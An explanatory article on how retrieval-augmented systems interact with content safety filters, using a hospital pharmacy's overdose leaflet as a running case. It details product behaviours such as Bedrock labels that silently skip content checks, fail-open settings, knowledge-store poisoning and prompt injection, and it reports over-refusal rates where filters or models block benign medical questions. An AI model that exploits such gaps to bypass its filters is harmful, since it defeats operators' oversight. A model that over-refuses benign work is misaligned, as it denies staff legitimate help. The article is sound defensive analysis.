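# How retrieval components interact with content safety filters in LLM systems

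## What retrieval and safety filters do, and what an exemption is

A large language model answers from what it learned in training, and that knowledge stops growing when training ends. It does not include a hospital's own drug policies, for example, and the model may make up an answer when it lacks the information. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. Before the model answers, the system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. Many of these systems also run a safety filter, a separate component that checks incoming or outgoing text and can block what it classifies as unsafe.

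Retrieval and safety filters can work against each other. An organisation may add a document to the collection because its staff have checked it and want people to read it, and the filter may then block it for the words that make it useful. An exemption is a rule that lets such text through even if the filter flags it, or that skips the check. It is hard to decide which text, if any, should be exempt.

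Suppose a hospital pharmacy runs an assistant that ward staff use and patients can reach through the hospital's website. Its collection includes a leaflet on a common medicine, which the pharmacy's committee wrote and approved. One paragraph gives the maximum daily dose and lists the signs of an overdose. The hospital's filter, which looks for self-harm content among other things, flags that paragraph.

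### From leaflet to answer

The system processes the leaflet before anybody asks a question. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, describe an offline stage in which software cuts documents into passages of a workable size for search. The simplest method cuts after a fixed length of text, with some overlap between neighbouring passages. It is fast, but it can separate sentences that belong together. The maximum dose might land in one passage and the advice to ring for help in the next, so that a reader gets the figure without the advice, even though the committee approved the leaflet as a whole.

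The software then builds an index. In the common version, described in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026), an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. Other systems match words instead. A careful builder also keeps metadata with each passage, such as the headings, timestamps and authorship listed in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Any rule that treats text according to its source depends on this metadata, because nobody can tell from a passage's words alone who approved it. The indexed passages make up the knowledge store.

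When a question comes in, the system converts it into a vector too and fetches the k passages that lie closest to it, where k is a small number that the builder chooses. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, fetched five at a time from about 20 million paragraphs of Wikipedia. The system then assembles a prompt. In their notation, the answer r is

r = G(i ⊕ D_k ⊕ q)

where q is the question, D_k the set of k passages, i an instruction (to use only these documents, for instance), ⊕ the template that joins the parts, and G the model. Nothing in the formula represents the person asking. In its basic form the search ranks passages by their likeness to the question, so the overdose paragraph comes back for anyone who asks about taking too much.

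Newer systems follow this order less strictly. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model chooses at run time whether to search, what to search for and how often. The pharmacy's assistant might search three times for one question, using terms the user never typed, and each search would bring in new passages.

### Blocks, refusals and errors

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) defines guardrails, the common name for safety filters, as modular filters over a model's inputs or outputs. An operator can update a guardrail without retraining the model it protects. Formally, a guardrail is a classifier that labels text safe or unsafe. Many guardrails are themselves language models. The filter that Microsoft runs alongside its hosted models grades text for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm on a four-step scale from safe to high. By default,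 it blocks anything rated medium or above in both prompts and answers.

Developers also train most chat models to decline certain requests themselves, in which case the user gets an ordinary reply saying something like "I can't help with that." This is a refusal, while a stop by a filter is a block. Products don't always use the terms this way. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* documents an interface that labels a stop by the safety classifier "refusal", while the model's own refusals arrive as standard text. Microsoft returns an error when its filter flags the prompt and marks the response "content_filter" when it flags the answer. The pharmacy has to know whether it is looking at a refusal or a block, because an exemption from the filter doesn't change the model's own refusals.

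Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, counted a filter's blocks separately from the model's refusals. They put the filter, called Jev, in front of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and sent the system 250 harmless questions from a test set designed to expose excessive caution. The filter blocked 24 questions and the model refused three, though one of those three was actually an answer that a keyword detector had misclassified as a refusal. Nearly all the excess caution therefore came from the filter. A model with heavier safety training might well refuse more, and the ratio probably doesn't carry over to other systems.

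Those 24 blocks are false positives, which are safe texts that the filter stops. A false negative is unsafe text that it lets through. Filters often produce a score and block text that scores above a threshold set by the operator. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives. Jev gave the question "What is suicide?" a score of 0.59, above the threshold of 0.5, but the model's answer, scored alone, got 0.03. Cognetti and Krishnamachari then tried sending questions with middling scores on to the model and checking the answer instead. The number of safe questions that got no answer fell from 27 to 10 of the 250. The number of questions from the harmful sets that got an answer rose from 17 to 40 of 720, though some of those answers may have been harmless. Checking the answer didn't remove every false positive, as a question about choking an opponent in judo failed both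 ways.

Filters vary considerably in how they strike this balance. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them and found some that wrongly blocked safe text far more often than they missed unsafe text. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on 1,100 harmful medical questions and 1,000 benign ones drawn from medical licensing exams. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small filter from Meta, blocked 98.6% of the harmful questions and 7.4% of the benign ones. OpenAI's moderation model blocked 46.0% and 0.2%, respectively.

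Which filter is better for the pharmacy depends on how rare harmful questions are. Suppose, for illustration, that ten in every thousand questions are harmful and that both filters perform as they did in the test. Llama Guard would catch nearly all ten but also block about 73 legitimate questions. OpenAI's model would catch four or five and block two legitimate ones. In the test, Llama Guard blocked a benign question about which infusion rates slow a patient's breathing in intensive care and how clinicians can prevent it, which is very close to what a pharmacy assistant is meant to answer.

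A false positive can be a problem even when the filter offers a polite substitute. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* tested a filter that replaced answers it judged incorrect with advice to contact a provider. The paper warned that the filter would likely be counterproductive in real use, because it would send patients to a provider with questions that their preparation instructions already answered.

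### Where the filter stands and what it reads

A filter can check the user's question, the retrieved passages or the model's answer. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* calls the corresponding components input, retrieval and output rails, and notes that input and output rails are the most common. The leaflet runs into a different problem at each point.

An input filter may block a question about the maximum dose before any search takes place, in which case exempting the leaflet has no effect. A retrieval filter checks the leaflet in its approved wording, whole or in excerpts. An output filter checks the model's answer, which usually rephrases the leaflet in words the committee never saw, and An and colleagues found that models can give unsafe answers even from safe documents. Before an engineer can exempt the leaflet, somebody has to specify at which stage the exemption applies and whether it covers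 only the leaflet's own words or also what the model writes from them.

If a system sends the whole assembled prompt to its input filter, rather than just the question, the filter reads the retrieved passages too. Clinical documents can trigger a filter even when the question isn't dangerous. *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, an early study with GPT-4, had to leave out 3 of 200 emergency-department notes because of the content filter on Microsoft's Azure service.

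Filters at the same point may also take different inputs. The output filters that She and colleagues define judge an answer together with the question that prompted it, but when Jev checked an answer, it did so without the question. This difference can matter a great deal for the leaflet.

### One sentence, two readers

A nurse preparing a patient to go home asks the assistant for his maximum daily dose and the signs of overdose his family should watch for. The leaflet's paragraph has the information she needs. If the filter blocks it, she loses time looking elsewhere or relies on memory.

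That evening, a visitor to the website writes that they can't see any way forward. In their next message, they ask for the maximum daily dose and the signs of overdose. The search returns the same paragraph. It is still accurate, but it is the wrong thing to send because this person urgently needs support and a way to reach a human being.

A filter that reads only the passage receives identical text in both cases, so it returns the same result. It therefore fails either the nurse, by blocking the text, or the visitor, by passing it. Neither a different threshold nor a better classifier will help, because the information that distinguishes the cases isn't in the passage. Reading the latest question as well may not be enough, since the two questions could match word for word. The filter would need the earlier message or some knowledge of who is asking.

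Safety rules that suit one of these readers can be wrong for the other. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two trainee clinical psychologists settle the rules for a mental-health chatbot. Under those rules, a question about medication quantities counts as a crisis signal, and a reply may educate the user about a medicine it names but never give a dose for it. These rules seem sensible for someone in distress, but in the pharmacy they would treat the nurse's question as a crisis and suppress the leaflet's most useful line.

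### What permission, and verified in what sense?

The pharmacist who wants the leaflet unblocked will probably argue that the nurse is authorised and the text is verified. Both words need unpacking.

Admission to the knowledge store means the system may retrieve a document. Permission to read means a particular user may see it. An exemption means the filter will not stop it. These are separate decisions, often made by different people, and they are easy to confuse. The pharmacy might admit a manufacturer's brochure for reference without vouching for its contents, and the hospital might admit incident reports that only senior staff can open. Neither decision is a reason to exempt the documents from the filter.

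Müller (2025), a developer writing on a Microsoft support forum, reported that a filter kept blocking his system's transcripts of psychology and psychiatry sessions on self-harm grounds. The system served licensed clinicians who had logged in, and the patients had consented. He had asked for an exception but could see no change. This is one person's account, and his system transcribed speech rather than searching a knowledge store. Still, the clinicians plainly had permission to read those notes, and that permission did not stop the filter from blocking them.

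"Verified" also has more than one meaning. It can mean that the text is accurate, that the organisation has approved it, or that it is safe to show to this user at this moment. A good textbook may be accurate without the hospital having approved it. The leaflet may stay approved for months after new guidance has made its dose wrong. The paragraph that the visitor in distress would receive is both accurate and approved, but nobody on the committee would want them to have it without help at hand.

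Of these, approval is the only one a store can record once and look up later. A text can become inaccurate without anyone changing the file, and whether it is safe depends on the reader. "Verified content" is therefore clearest as a term for text that a named person or process has approved, in a stated version, for a stated use. Provenance is the record of where the text came from, who approved it and what has happened to it since. If the committee approved the leaflet for ward staff, that approval doesn't cover the public website. A passage cut from the leaflet, or a model's paraphrase of it, is arguably not the version the committee approved.

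The pharmacy has four options. It could screen everything, so that the filter checks every question, passage and answer, and a block stands no matter who approved the text. It could exempt by source, so that text from a named and approved origin, such as the committee's own leaflets, passes whatever it contains. It could exempt by content, so that particular statements pass, such as the maximum dose in its approved wording, while the rest of the leaflet is still subject to the filter. Or it could exempt nothing and have the filter base its decision on more context, including where the passage came from, the user's role and the earlier conversation.

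## How current products connect the knowledge store to the filter

Developers can only filter retrieved passages in the ways their software supports. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails has a dedicated step for checking them. Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services product for hosting language models, mainly check what goes into the model and what comes out. Bedrock also lets a developer mark which parts of a prompt the filter should read, but one of those marks exempts a retrieved passage from every check for harmful content before the model reads it, even if nobody meant to exempt it.

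### NeMo Guardrails: a step for passages

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit that an organisation runs itself. When a nurse asks for a drug's maximum dose, input rails first check her question. The software then searches the knowledge store, and retrieval rails check the passages before they reach the model. A retrieval rail can reject a passage, which keeps it out of the prompt, or alter it, for instance by masking a patient's name. The model answers from the remaining passages, and output rails check the answer.

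A rail runs only if the operator lists it in a configuration file. If the operator sets up only the common input and output rails, text from the store may reach the model without passing through a filter. NVIDIA doesn't impose a filter either, so the pharmacy can drop any rail. It can also write its own, including one that checks who approved a passage and handles it accordingly. In principle the toolkit can carry out any of the four options, but the pharmacy has to build and maintain the one it wants.

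### Azure and Google Cloud: the whole prompt

On Azure, the developer's application usually assembles the prompt and sends it to the model in one piece. As of 2025, Microsoft's filter checked that prompt, including any retrieved passages, and then the model's answer. The three emergency-department notes probably triggered the filter this way. An operator can adjust the severity thresholds but needs Microsoft's approval to turn the harm filters off.

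Azure also offers an optional check for embedded instructions, meaning text in a document that is addressed to the model and meant to change what it does. The developer marks where each document begins and ends so that the check can find it. The overdose paragraph contains no such instructions and should pass this check, but the harm filters could still block it. Operators can also add blocklists of terms to stop in prompts or answers. A blocklist can only make the filter stricter, so the pharmacy can't use one to let the leaflet through.

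Google Cloud offers two tools for filtering content. Its Gemini models have safety settings for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. As of 2025, these settings blocked nothing by default on the newer models, but operators could not turn off the protection against child sexual abuse material. Model Armor is a separate screening service that also works with other companies' models. The application sends it a prompt or an answer and gets a verdict back. At that time, it had separate operations for prompts and answers but none for retrieved passages, so a developer who wanted to screen a passage by itself had to submit it as a user prompt.

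### What a Bedrock guardrail reads

In autumn 2026, AWS's undated user guide described a Bedrock guardrail as a set of policies that the operator picks: content filters for harmful material, denied topics, word filters, and filters for sensitive information such as names and email addresses. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Bedrock checks the input against all the chosen policies in parallel to save time. If a policy blocks the input, the user gets a preset message and Bedrock discards the model's work. Otherwise, the guardrail checks the answer, and Bedrock returns it unchanged, replaces it with the preset message, or masks part of it.

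The pharmacy needs to know whether "input" includes the leaflet. The answer is hard to find for knowledge bases, Bedrock's ready-made retrieval service. Some of AWS's wording suggests that it does. AWS's *Knowledge Bases for Amazon Bedrock now lets you configure Guardrails* (2024), which introduced the feature, describes guardrails on "the input sent to the model", and in a RAG system that input contains the retrieved passages. The current page, AWS's *Configure and customize queries and response generation*, similarly refers to "model inputs and responses".

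Other AWS pages suggest that the guardrail doesn't check retrieved passages. *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications Using Amazon Bedrock* describes an architecture that checks the prompt against the guardrail before retrieval, so that check can't cover the passages. AWS also describes the part of the prompt template where knowledge bases insert search results as belonging to a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes. In direct calls to a model, guardrails skip system prompts by default. If the same rule applies to knowledge bases, the guardrail never checks the leaflet, but AWS doesn't state whether it does.

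AWS's *AgentsforBedrockRuntime / Client / retrieve* describes a request that fetches passages without generating an answer. The request accepts a guardrail and reports whether it intervened, but here too the documentation is unclear, because it doesn't specify whether the guardrail reads the question, the passages or both. In Flows, Bedrock's tool for chaining steps together, a knowledge-base step can have a guardrail only if it also generates an answer, according to AWS's *Include guardrails in your flow in Amazon Bedrock*. The many developers who fetch passages in one call and generate the answer in another would need to attach the guardrail to the second call.

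A pharmacy can test whether its guardrail checks retrieved passages. It sets the guardrail to block a made-up word on the input side only, puts that word in a test leaflet, and asks a question that retrieves the leaflet without using the word. If the guardrail intervenes, it is checking the passages.

### How a label for one check cancels the others

Developers who assemble their own prompts have more control, because they can tag the parts that the guardrail should process. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* uses a RAG system as its first example. The developer wrote the system prompt and the search results come from trusted documentation, so the guardrail may only need to evaluate the user's question. Evaluating less text is also faster and cheaper. If a prompt contains any of these tags, the guardrail ignores everything outside them.

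This is effectively an exemption by source. It applies to everything the search returns, including both the committee's leaflet and the manufacturer's brochure that nobody vouched for, unless the developer writes code to tell them apart.

AWS has also published the opposite advice. *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, recommends tagging retrieved content as user input so that the guardrail can check it for hidden instructions. If only the pharmacy's committee can add documents, leaving them untagged saves time at fairly low risk, but a store that takes in web pages or email needs the check. A developer who copies the first example into the second kind of system gets no warning. Bedrock's filter for attempts to override the developer's instructions doesn't run without tags, and if only the question is tagged, it doesn't check the retrieved passages.

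The tag for grounding checks causes the more serious problem. A grounding check tests whether the retrieved passages support an answer, so the developer has to tag the passages, which Bedrock calls the grounding source, and the user's query. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* states that text with only one of these tags goes only to the grounding check. It skips the content filters, denied topics, word filters, sensitive-information filters and checks for hidden instructions.

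A developer who adds a grounding check to make the system safer may not realize that labeling a passage "grounding source" switches off five other checks on it, because the label seems only to describe the text. Labeling the user's question as a query has the same effect. AWS's sample code for its Converse interface uses both labels without the extra label that would restore the other policies, so a system built from it would check the model's answer for harmful content but not the user's question.

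The effect of each arrangement on the input is as follows.

| How the developer marks the prompt | Other policies read the question | Other policies read the passages |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | Yes, except the check for hidden instructions | Yes, with the same exception, unless the passages sit in a system prompt |
| Guard tag on the question only | Yes | No |
| Question labelled as query, passages as grounding source | No | No |
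| Those labels plus the guard label on both | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows the remedy, which in the Converse interface means adding one word to each list of labels. In the older interface, AWS recommends placing the grounding tag inside a guard tag, but it also prohibits nested tags on its tagging page for that interface. The ban may cover only nested tags of the same kind, but a developer would have to test this.

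Azure's document marks also identify text as a document for the filter, but they add a check, whereas a Bedrock developer who marks a passage as reference material and does nothing else loses checks. Somebody moving the pharmacy's assistant from one service to the other could easily assume that marking works the same way in both.

### The products side by side

The entries for NeMo Guardrails, Azure and Google Cloud describe these products as of 2025, and the Bedrock entry describes AWS's guide as of autumn 2026.

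| Product | Points screened | What the operator can switch off | What the operator cannot switch off | What happens on a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | Question, retrieved passages and answer, each with its own rails | Every rail | Nothing | The rail blocks or alters the text |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Question and answer; passages too, depending on tags and on where they sit in the prompt | Every policy, and the check on any part of the prompt | No policy is compulsory | The guardrail blocks the text, masks sensitive information, or only reports what it found |
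| Azure content filters | Whole prompt and answer; optional check of marked documents for embedded instructions | Optional checks and blocklists; the harm filters only with Microsoft's approval | The harm filters, for operators without that approval | The filter blocks the text or annotates it |
| Gemini safety settings | Prompt and answer | The four adjustable categories | Protection against child sexual abuse material | The service blocks the text |
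| Google Model Armor | Any prompt or answer that the application submits | Most filters | The filter for child sexual abuse material | The service reports or blocks the text, and can mask personal data |

The last column is important for the leaflet because Bedrock can't always hide one line and leave the rest. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, masking works only with the sensitive-information filters. If the overdose paragraph triggers a content filter or a denied topic, the guardrail can block it or report it and let it pass, but it can't remove just the offending sentence.

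### The leaflet in two of these systems

Suppose the pharmacy builds its assistant with NeMo Guardrails and adds a retrieval rail that looks for self-harm content. The nurse's question passes the input rails, but the retrieval rail rejects the overdose paragraph that the search finds. Unless the builder has arranged for the request to end there, the model still receives the question about the maximum dose, along with the leaflet's other passages, perhaps on storage and side effects. It may reply that it can't answer. It may also supply a dose from its training, and the nurse would have no way to tell that this was an unchecked figure rather than the one the committee approved. A rail that rejects a passage should therefore either stop the request or make the answer disclose that the system withheld something.

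Suppose the pharmacy uses Bedrock instead, with self-harm as a denied topic and a grounding check copied from AWS's sample. The nurse's question has only the query label and the approved leaflet has only the grounding-source label, so the denied-topic policy checks neither. The model paraphrases the leaflet in an answer that includes the dose and the signs of overdose. The guardrail then checks the answer and, if it matches the denied topic, replaces all of it with the preset message. Otherwise, the nurse receives the answer.

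The visitor to the website fares worse in this second system. Their message about seeing no way forward also has the query label, so the denied-topic policy doesn't check it, nor does it check their question about the dose. It checks only the model's answer, and a faithful answer drawn from the leaflet contains no sign of the person's distress.

Adding the guard label to the question partly fixes this, because the policy would then check the first message when it arrives, though it might not check that message again later. AWS suggests leaving the conversation history untagged, since the guardrail may already have evaluated it in earlier turns. That is reasonable for a message that is harmful in itself, but it prevents the guardrail from evaluating the visitor's dosage question together with the message before it.

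NeMo Guardrails doesn't automatically do better. Its retrieval rail would withhold the overdose paragraph from everyone, not just the visitor, and its input rail can take the earlier message into account only if the builder passes that message to it.

### Other ways for text to go unchecked

Some gaps come from settings rather than the text. AWS publishes a ready-made chatbot, QnABot, that can apply guardrails at three points: before it processes the question, during the call to the model, and on the final response. Each point needs a guardrail's identifier and version number. If an administrator enters the identifier for the model call but omits the version, QnABot applies no guardrail to that call, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Integration* explains, even though the settings page would still show the identifier.

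A filter can also return an error or take too long to respond. MuleSoft's gateway, which can send an application's traffic to a Bedrock guardrail, lets the operator choose what happens in these cases. By default, the gateway rejects the request. With the "fail open" setting, it lets all text through without moderation for as long as the fault lasts. A pharmacy might use this setting for ward staff, who may need an answer quickly, but not for its public website.

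Search rules can cause a similar problem. By default, an application can search every record in a Bedrock knowledge base, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing guardrails in Knowledge Bases for Amazon Bedrock* (2024), a repost of another AWS article. The pharmacy can narrow the search with rules on metadata. For example, it might use the "not equals" rule to exclude documents whose status is "withdrawn". But as AWS defines that rule, it also returns documents with no status, so a leaflet that somebody uploaded without filling in the field would come back along with the approved ones. Requiring the status to equal "approved" keeps such documents out. These rules control retrieval and don't affect the guardrail, but any exemption that relies on the same field is also affected when that field is blank.

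Systems in which the model decides what to search for create additional text that a filter may not check. The model often issues its searches as tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. According to AWS, its sensitive-information filter doesn't evaluate the arguments of tool calls. If the nurse mentions a patient by name and the model puts that name into a search, the filter won't block or mask it there.

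Testing a guardrail by hand in the AWS web console may not show how it behaves in the live application. AWS notes that developers can limit checks to part of the prompt only through its software kit, not in the console. A pharmacist who pastes the leaflet into the console and sees a block learns how the guardrail treats the leaflet when it checks the text. But the live application may have tags that exclude the leaflet from checks.

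### Screening once or at every question

All the checks so far happen after a user asks a question. An operator can also screen documents at ingestion, when they enter the store. AWS warns that unless personal data is removed first, the system may retrieve it and reveal it to someone who has no right to see it. One of the two designs AWS offers redacts personal data from documents before storing them.

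For the leaflet, the main advantage of checking at ingestion is that a person has time to review what the filter flags, which isn't possible in the middle of a conversation. If the overdose paragraph triggers the self-harm policy on a Monday, a pharmacist can read it on Tuesday and record a decision before any nurse needs it. Bedrock has the tools for this kind of review. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* describes an operation that checks a text without calling a model, and AWS also offers a detect mode that reports what a policy found without blocking it. The pharmacy could run its entire collection through the guardrail and list the leaflets it flags. It would have to label each one as a user's input or a model's output, though, since the operation has no label for a stored document.

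The same list would show how sensitive the filter is. In Bedrock, a content filter set to high strength blocks even text classified as harmful with only low confidence. AWS suggests trying a lower strength if such blocks are unwanted. That may let some leaflets through, but it also relaxes the filter for everything else it checks.

Screening at ingestion also takes fewer checks. Suppose the pharmacy's leaflets come to 4,000 passages, and the assistant answers 1,000 questions a day using five passages each, the most a Bedrock knowledge base returns by default. Screening at ingestion takes 4,000 checks, plus a few whenever the committee revises a leaflet. Screening at query time takes up to 5,000 checks every day, each while a user waits. Agentic RAG can lengthen the wait. AWS's *Use agentic retrieval to query a knowledge base* describes a version in which one question can lead to several rounds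 of searching and to fetching a complete document.

Filtering at ingestion can't take the question into account, so it treats the leaflet the same way for the nurse and the visitor. If the pharmacy redacts the overdose signs at this stage, the nurse loses them too. The other design AWS proposes, role-based access, keeps the document whole and controls who can retrieve it. AWS's guidance combines this with different guardrails for different groups of users. Ward staff could then have a guardrail without the self-harm topic, while the public website's guardrail still includes it. This doesn't identify a member of staff in distress, but it does separate the nurse from most of the people the filter was meant to protect.

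Query-time screening only has this advantage if the filter receives the question as well as the passage. A filter that receives only the passage will normally give the same result at every request as it did at ingestion, and the pharmacy will pay for each check. Repeating the check does catch changes to the document or the filter. AWS updates the models behind its guardrails automatically and advises customers to keep testing, so a leaflet that passed in March might not pass in October. A pharmacy that screens at ingestion should store each result with its date and filter version, and screen the collection again after each update it learns of.

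The text screened at ingestion can also differ from the text the model receives. Bedrock can store small passages as parts of larger ones and return the larger passage when several small ones from the same section match a question. AWS's agentic version can expand a result to the full document. If the pharmacy screened only the small passages, the filter never checked the larger text as a whole. The dose and the list of overdose signs might each pass separately but trigger the filter when combined. The safest unit to screen at ingestion is the largest one the system can return.

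Some operators will have to use both stages. AWS supports blocking but not masking in agentic retrieval, so a hospital that relies on the guardrail to mask patients' names in ordinary answers can't rely on it to mask them in agentic ones. The hospital can either let the guardrail block any answer that contains a name or remove the names before the documents enter the store.

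## The case for screening everything, whatever its source

If the pharmacy screens everything, its filter treats the committee's leaflet like a web page or a stranger's question. A defender of this policy can accept that a committee of pharmacists judges leaflets better than a classifier does and still oppose an exemption, because the leaflet can change in many ways between the committee's meeting and the nurse's question.

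### Many writers and old approvals

The committee approves the leaflet, but other people and programs put it in the store. Somebody converts the file, software cuts it into passages, an administrator fills in the source field, and a contractor may later move the whole collection to a new system. Any of them can change the text or attach the committee's name to something it never saw. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from a list of security risks compiled by the open specialist community OWASP, includes insiders, user prompts and unverified suppliers among the possible sources of poisoned data, and notes that poisoning can also be unintentional. Research has shown that people can change what a system does by poisoning its knowledge store. Exempting part of the store from screening makes that part the most useful place to put harmful text.

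An exemption from screening can also become outdated. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes how an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision if a system checks an AI agent's permissions only at start-up. The guidance is about permission to act, but the comparison with documents seems fair, since an exemption is also an "allow" decision that somebody made once. Suppose the pharmacy exempts the leaflet in March, when only ward staff use the assistant, and opens the assistant to the public in September. Unless somebody withdraws the exemption, it then covers readers whom nobody considered when granting it.

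Exempting a source from screening changes the outcome only for passages that the filter would have flagged. If the filter is any good, harmful passages are more common among those than in the source as a whole.

Finally, one rule for all text is easier to audit. An auditor can pick an answer from the logs and check whether the filter screened each passage behind it. If the pharmacy grants exemptions, the auditor also has to find out which exemptions applied that day, who granted them, and whether the file was still the version the committee approved. OWASP recommends detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter, which would help in either case. But a single rule only helps if the system follows it. With the Bedrock labels described earlier, a pharmacy could believe it screens everything when its guardrail skips both the question and the leaflet.

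### What official guidance supports

Security agencies have a technical reason for distrusting retrieved text. The embedded instructions that Azure's optional check looks for are one form of prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. Database developers can separate commands from data so reliably that the software never runs data as a command. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything in the prompt, so it has no such separation between the developer's instructions and a sentence in the leaflet. David C thinks developers may never fully fix this.

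The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* recommends prompts that present retrieved documents as data to analyse rather than commands to follow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend overlapping controls wherever information enters or leaves a system, including when software prepares the data. They also advise organisations to align these controls with the Zero Trust Architecture of NIST, the US standards agency, under which a system verifies every request, even those from inside its own network.

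FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, publishes a control called *Data Filtering From External Knowledge Bases*. The control requires software to scan all data for sensitive content before indexing it, even if the data comes from an approved source. It separately requires rules that keep unapproved sources out.

None of this quite justifies blocking the overdose paragraph. "Untrusted" in these documents mostly means that a system shouldn't take orders from a text or assume that nobody has tampered with it. A leaflet can still be safe for a nurse to read even if the model shouldn't follow instructions in it. The scan that FINOS requires is meant to stop an organisation's sensitive knowledge from being exposed or manipulated, not to find mentions of self-harm. The same guidance also takes a text's source into account. OWASP advises operators to accept data only from trusted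 and verified sources, and the Australian guidance recommends that agents consider how far to trust a source when they make decisions. It is reasonable to conclude that the pharmacy should check the leaflet for hidden instructions and signs of tampering, but this guidance doesn't settle whether it should also suppress the leaflet because of its subject.

A content filter also cannot catch everything that might go wrong with a document. If a typing error doubles the maximum dose, a self-harm filter will probably react the same way to the wrong figure as to the right one. Only a pharmacist or a comparison with the approved version would find the mistake. David C is sceptical of filters even against prompt injection. He warns developers to be wary of blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can always find another wording, and prefers fixed limits on what the system can do. He also passes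 on the idea that when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Fooling an assistant that can only display leaflets would then be much less dangerous than fooling one that can order medicines.

### How often do these attacks happen?

The evidence on how common such attacks are is mixed. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list in August, drawing on records of real incidents as well as expert judgement. Invicti, a security vendor, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the compilers gathered 7,714 incidents and found enough detail to classify 6,639. They based three-quarters of the ranking on a vote by practitioners and one quarter on the incidents. Prompt injection stayed first, and weaknesses in retrieval stores fell from eighth to ninth.

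Prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone. The compilers call this a "defense effect", meaning that security teams know the problem well and work hard on it, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if the attacks were rare or hard to notice, and the incident data can't show which explanation is correct. Misinformation had the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom among practitioners and near the top by incidents. A pharmacy therefore has reason to worry at least as much about wrong doses as about hidden instructions.

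Even rare attacks on a store deserve attention. Invicti points out that an instruction planted in a store remains there after a conversation ends and can affect every later conversation that retrieves it. This is a good reason to screen texts at ingestion, when a single check could prevent harm to many users. The operator would still have to decide what to do when the check flags a legitimate text.

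### False positives on professional material

Screening every passage gives the filter more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags a safe passage with probability p, and the system retrieves k safe passages for a question. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In the medical test described earlier, the false-positive rate was 7.4% for Llama Guard 3 1B and 0.2% for OpenAI's moderation model. If these rates also held for passages, a system that fetches five passages per question would have at least one wrongly flagged on about 32% of harmless questions with Llama Guard and about 1% with OpenAI's model. These figures are only illustrative because the test used exam questions rather than leaflets.

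The errors probably wouldn't be independent either. Passages about the same subject use the same words, so a filter that flags one paragraph on overdose is likely to flag the next. Fewer questions would run into a false positive than the formula predicts, but the filter would repeatedly block staff who work with overdose, sedation or suicide risk. The system could be nearly useless to the poisons team even if the average rate were low.

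Other professions have similar complaints. Graphwise's *LLM Content Safety and Filtering Issues* (2026), a help page for software that uses a language model to draft lists of concepts, warns that the model may refuse legitimate work on clinical trials, narcotics, money laundering or litigation strategies. The page attributes the problem to both the model and the provider's safety settings, so it probably mixes refusals by the model with blocks by the provider's filters. It is a vendor's account of trouble its customers may have, and it gives no rates.

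The page's first suggestion is to send the same request again, because a model may flag it once and pass it the next time. This weakens the argument that screening everything makes auditing easy. If a filter behaves this way, the pharmacy can apply one rule to every text and still get different results for the same leaflet on different days. The auditor could confirm that the check took place but not predict its outcome.

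### When passages make the model refuse

Models can also react badly to what they retrieve, even when no external filter is triggered. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces RagRefuse, a benchmark that measures this. Each of its 2,970 samples pairs a question with three, five or seven passages, and the samples cover medicine, chemistry, cybersecurity, law, finance and a general category. The harmful questions and texts came from existing datasets, and a language model wrote harmless counterparts on the same subjects. The benchmark combines benign and harmful passages in 15 fixed patterns, such as three benign passages, or one benign passage between two harmful ones.

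They set aside 495 samples for testing, of which 263 had a benign question. A second language model judged whether each response was an answer, a direct refusal, or an indirect refusal that offered something else instead. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign questions that got either kind of refusal:

ORR = (direct refusals + indirect refusals) / benign questions

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused 53.4% of the benign questions. Qwen1.5-7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, refused 4.7%. The Llama model seldom refused when all the passages were benign, but a single harmful passage between two benign ones doubled its refusal rate. It refused chemistry questions most often, followed by medicine and law. Going from three passages to seven in the same pattern increased refusals by about 20–25%, though Maskey and colleagues don't make clear whether they mean percentage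 points or a relative increase.

These figures count refusals by the answering model. The experiment used no external filter, so they don't measure how often a guardrail would block the same material. They do show that a safety mechanism that reads the whole prompt may reject a harmless question because of a passage in the prompt.

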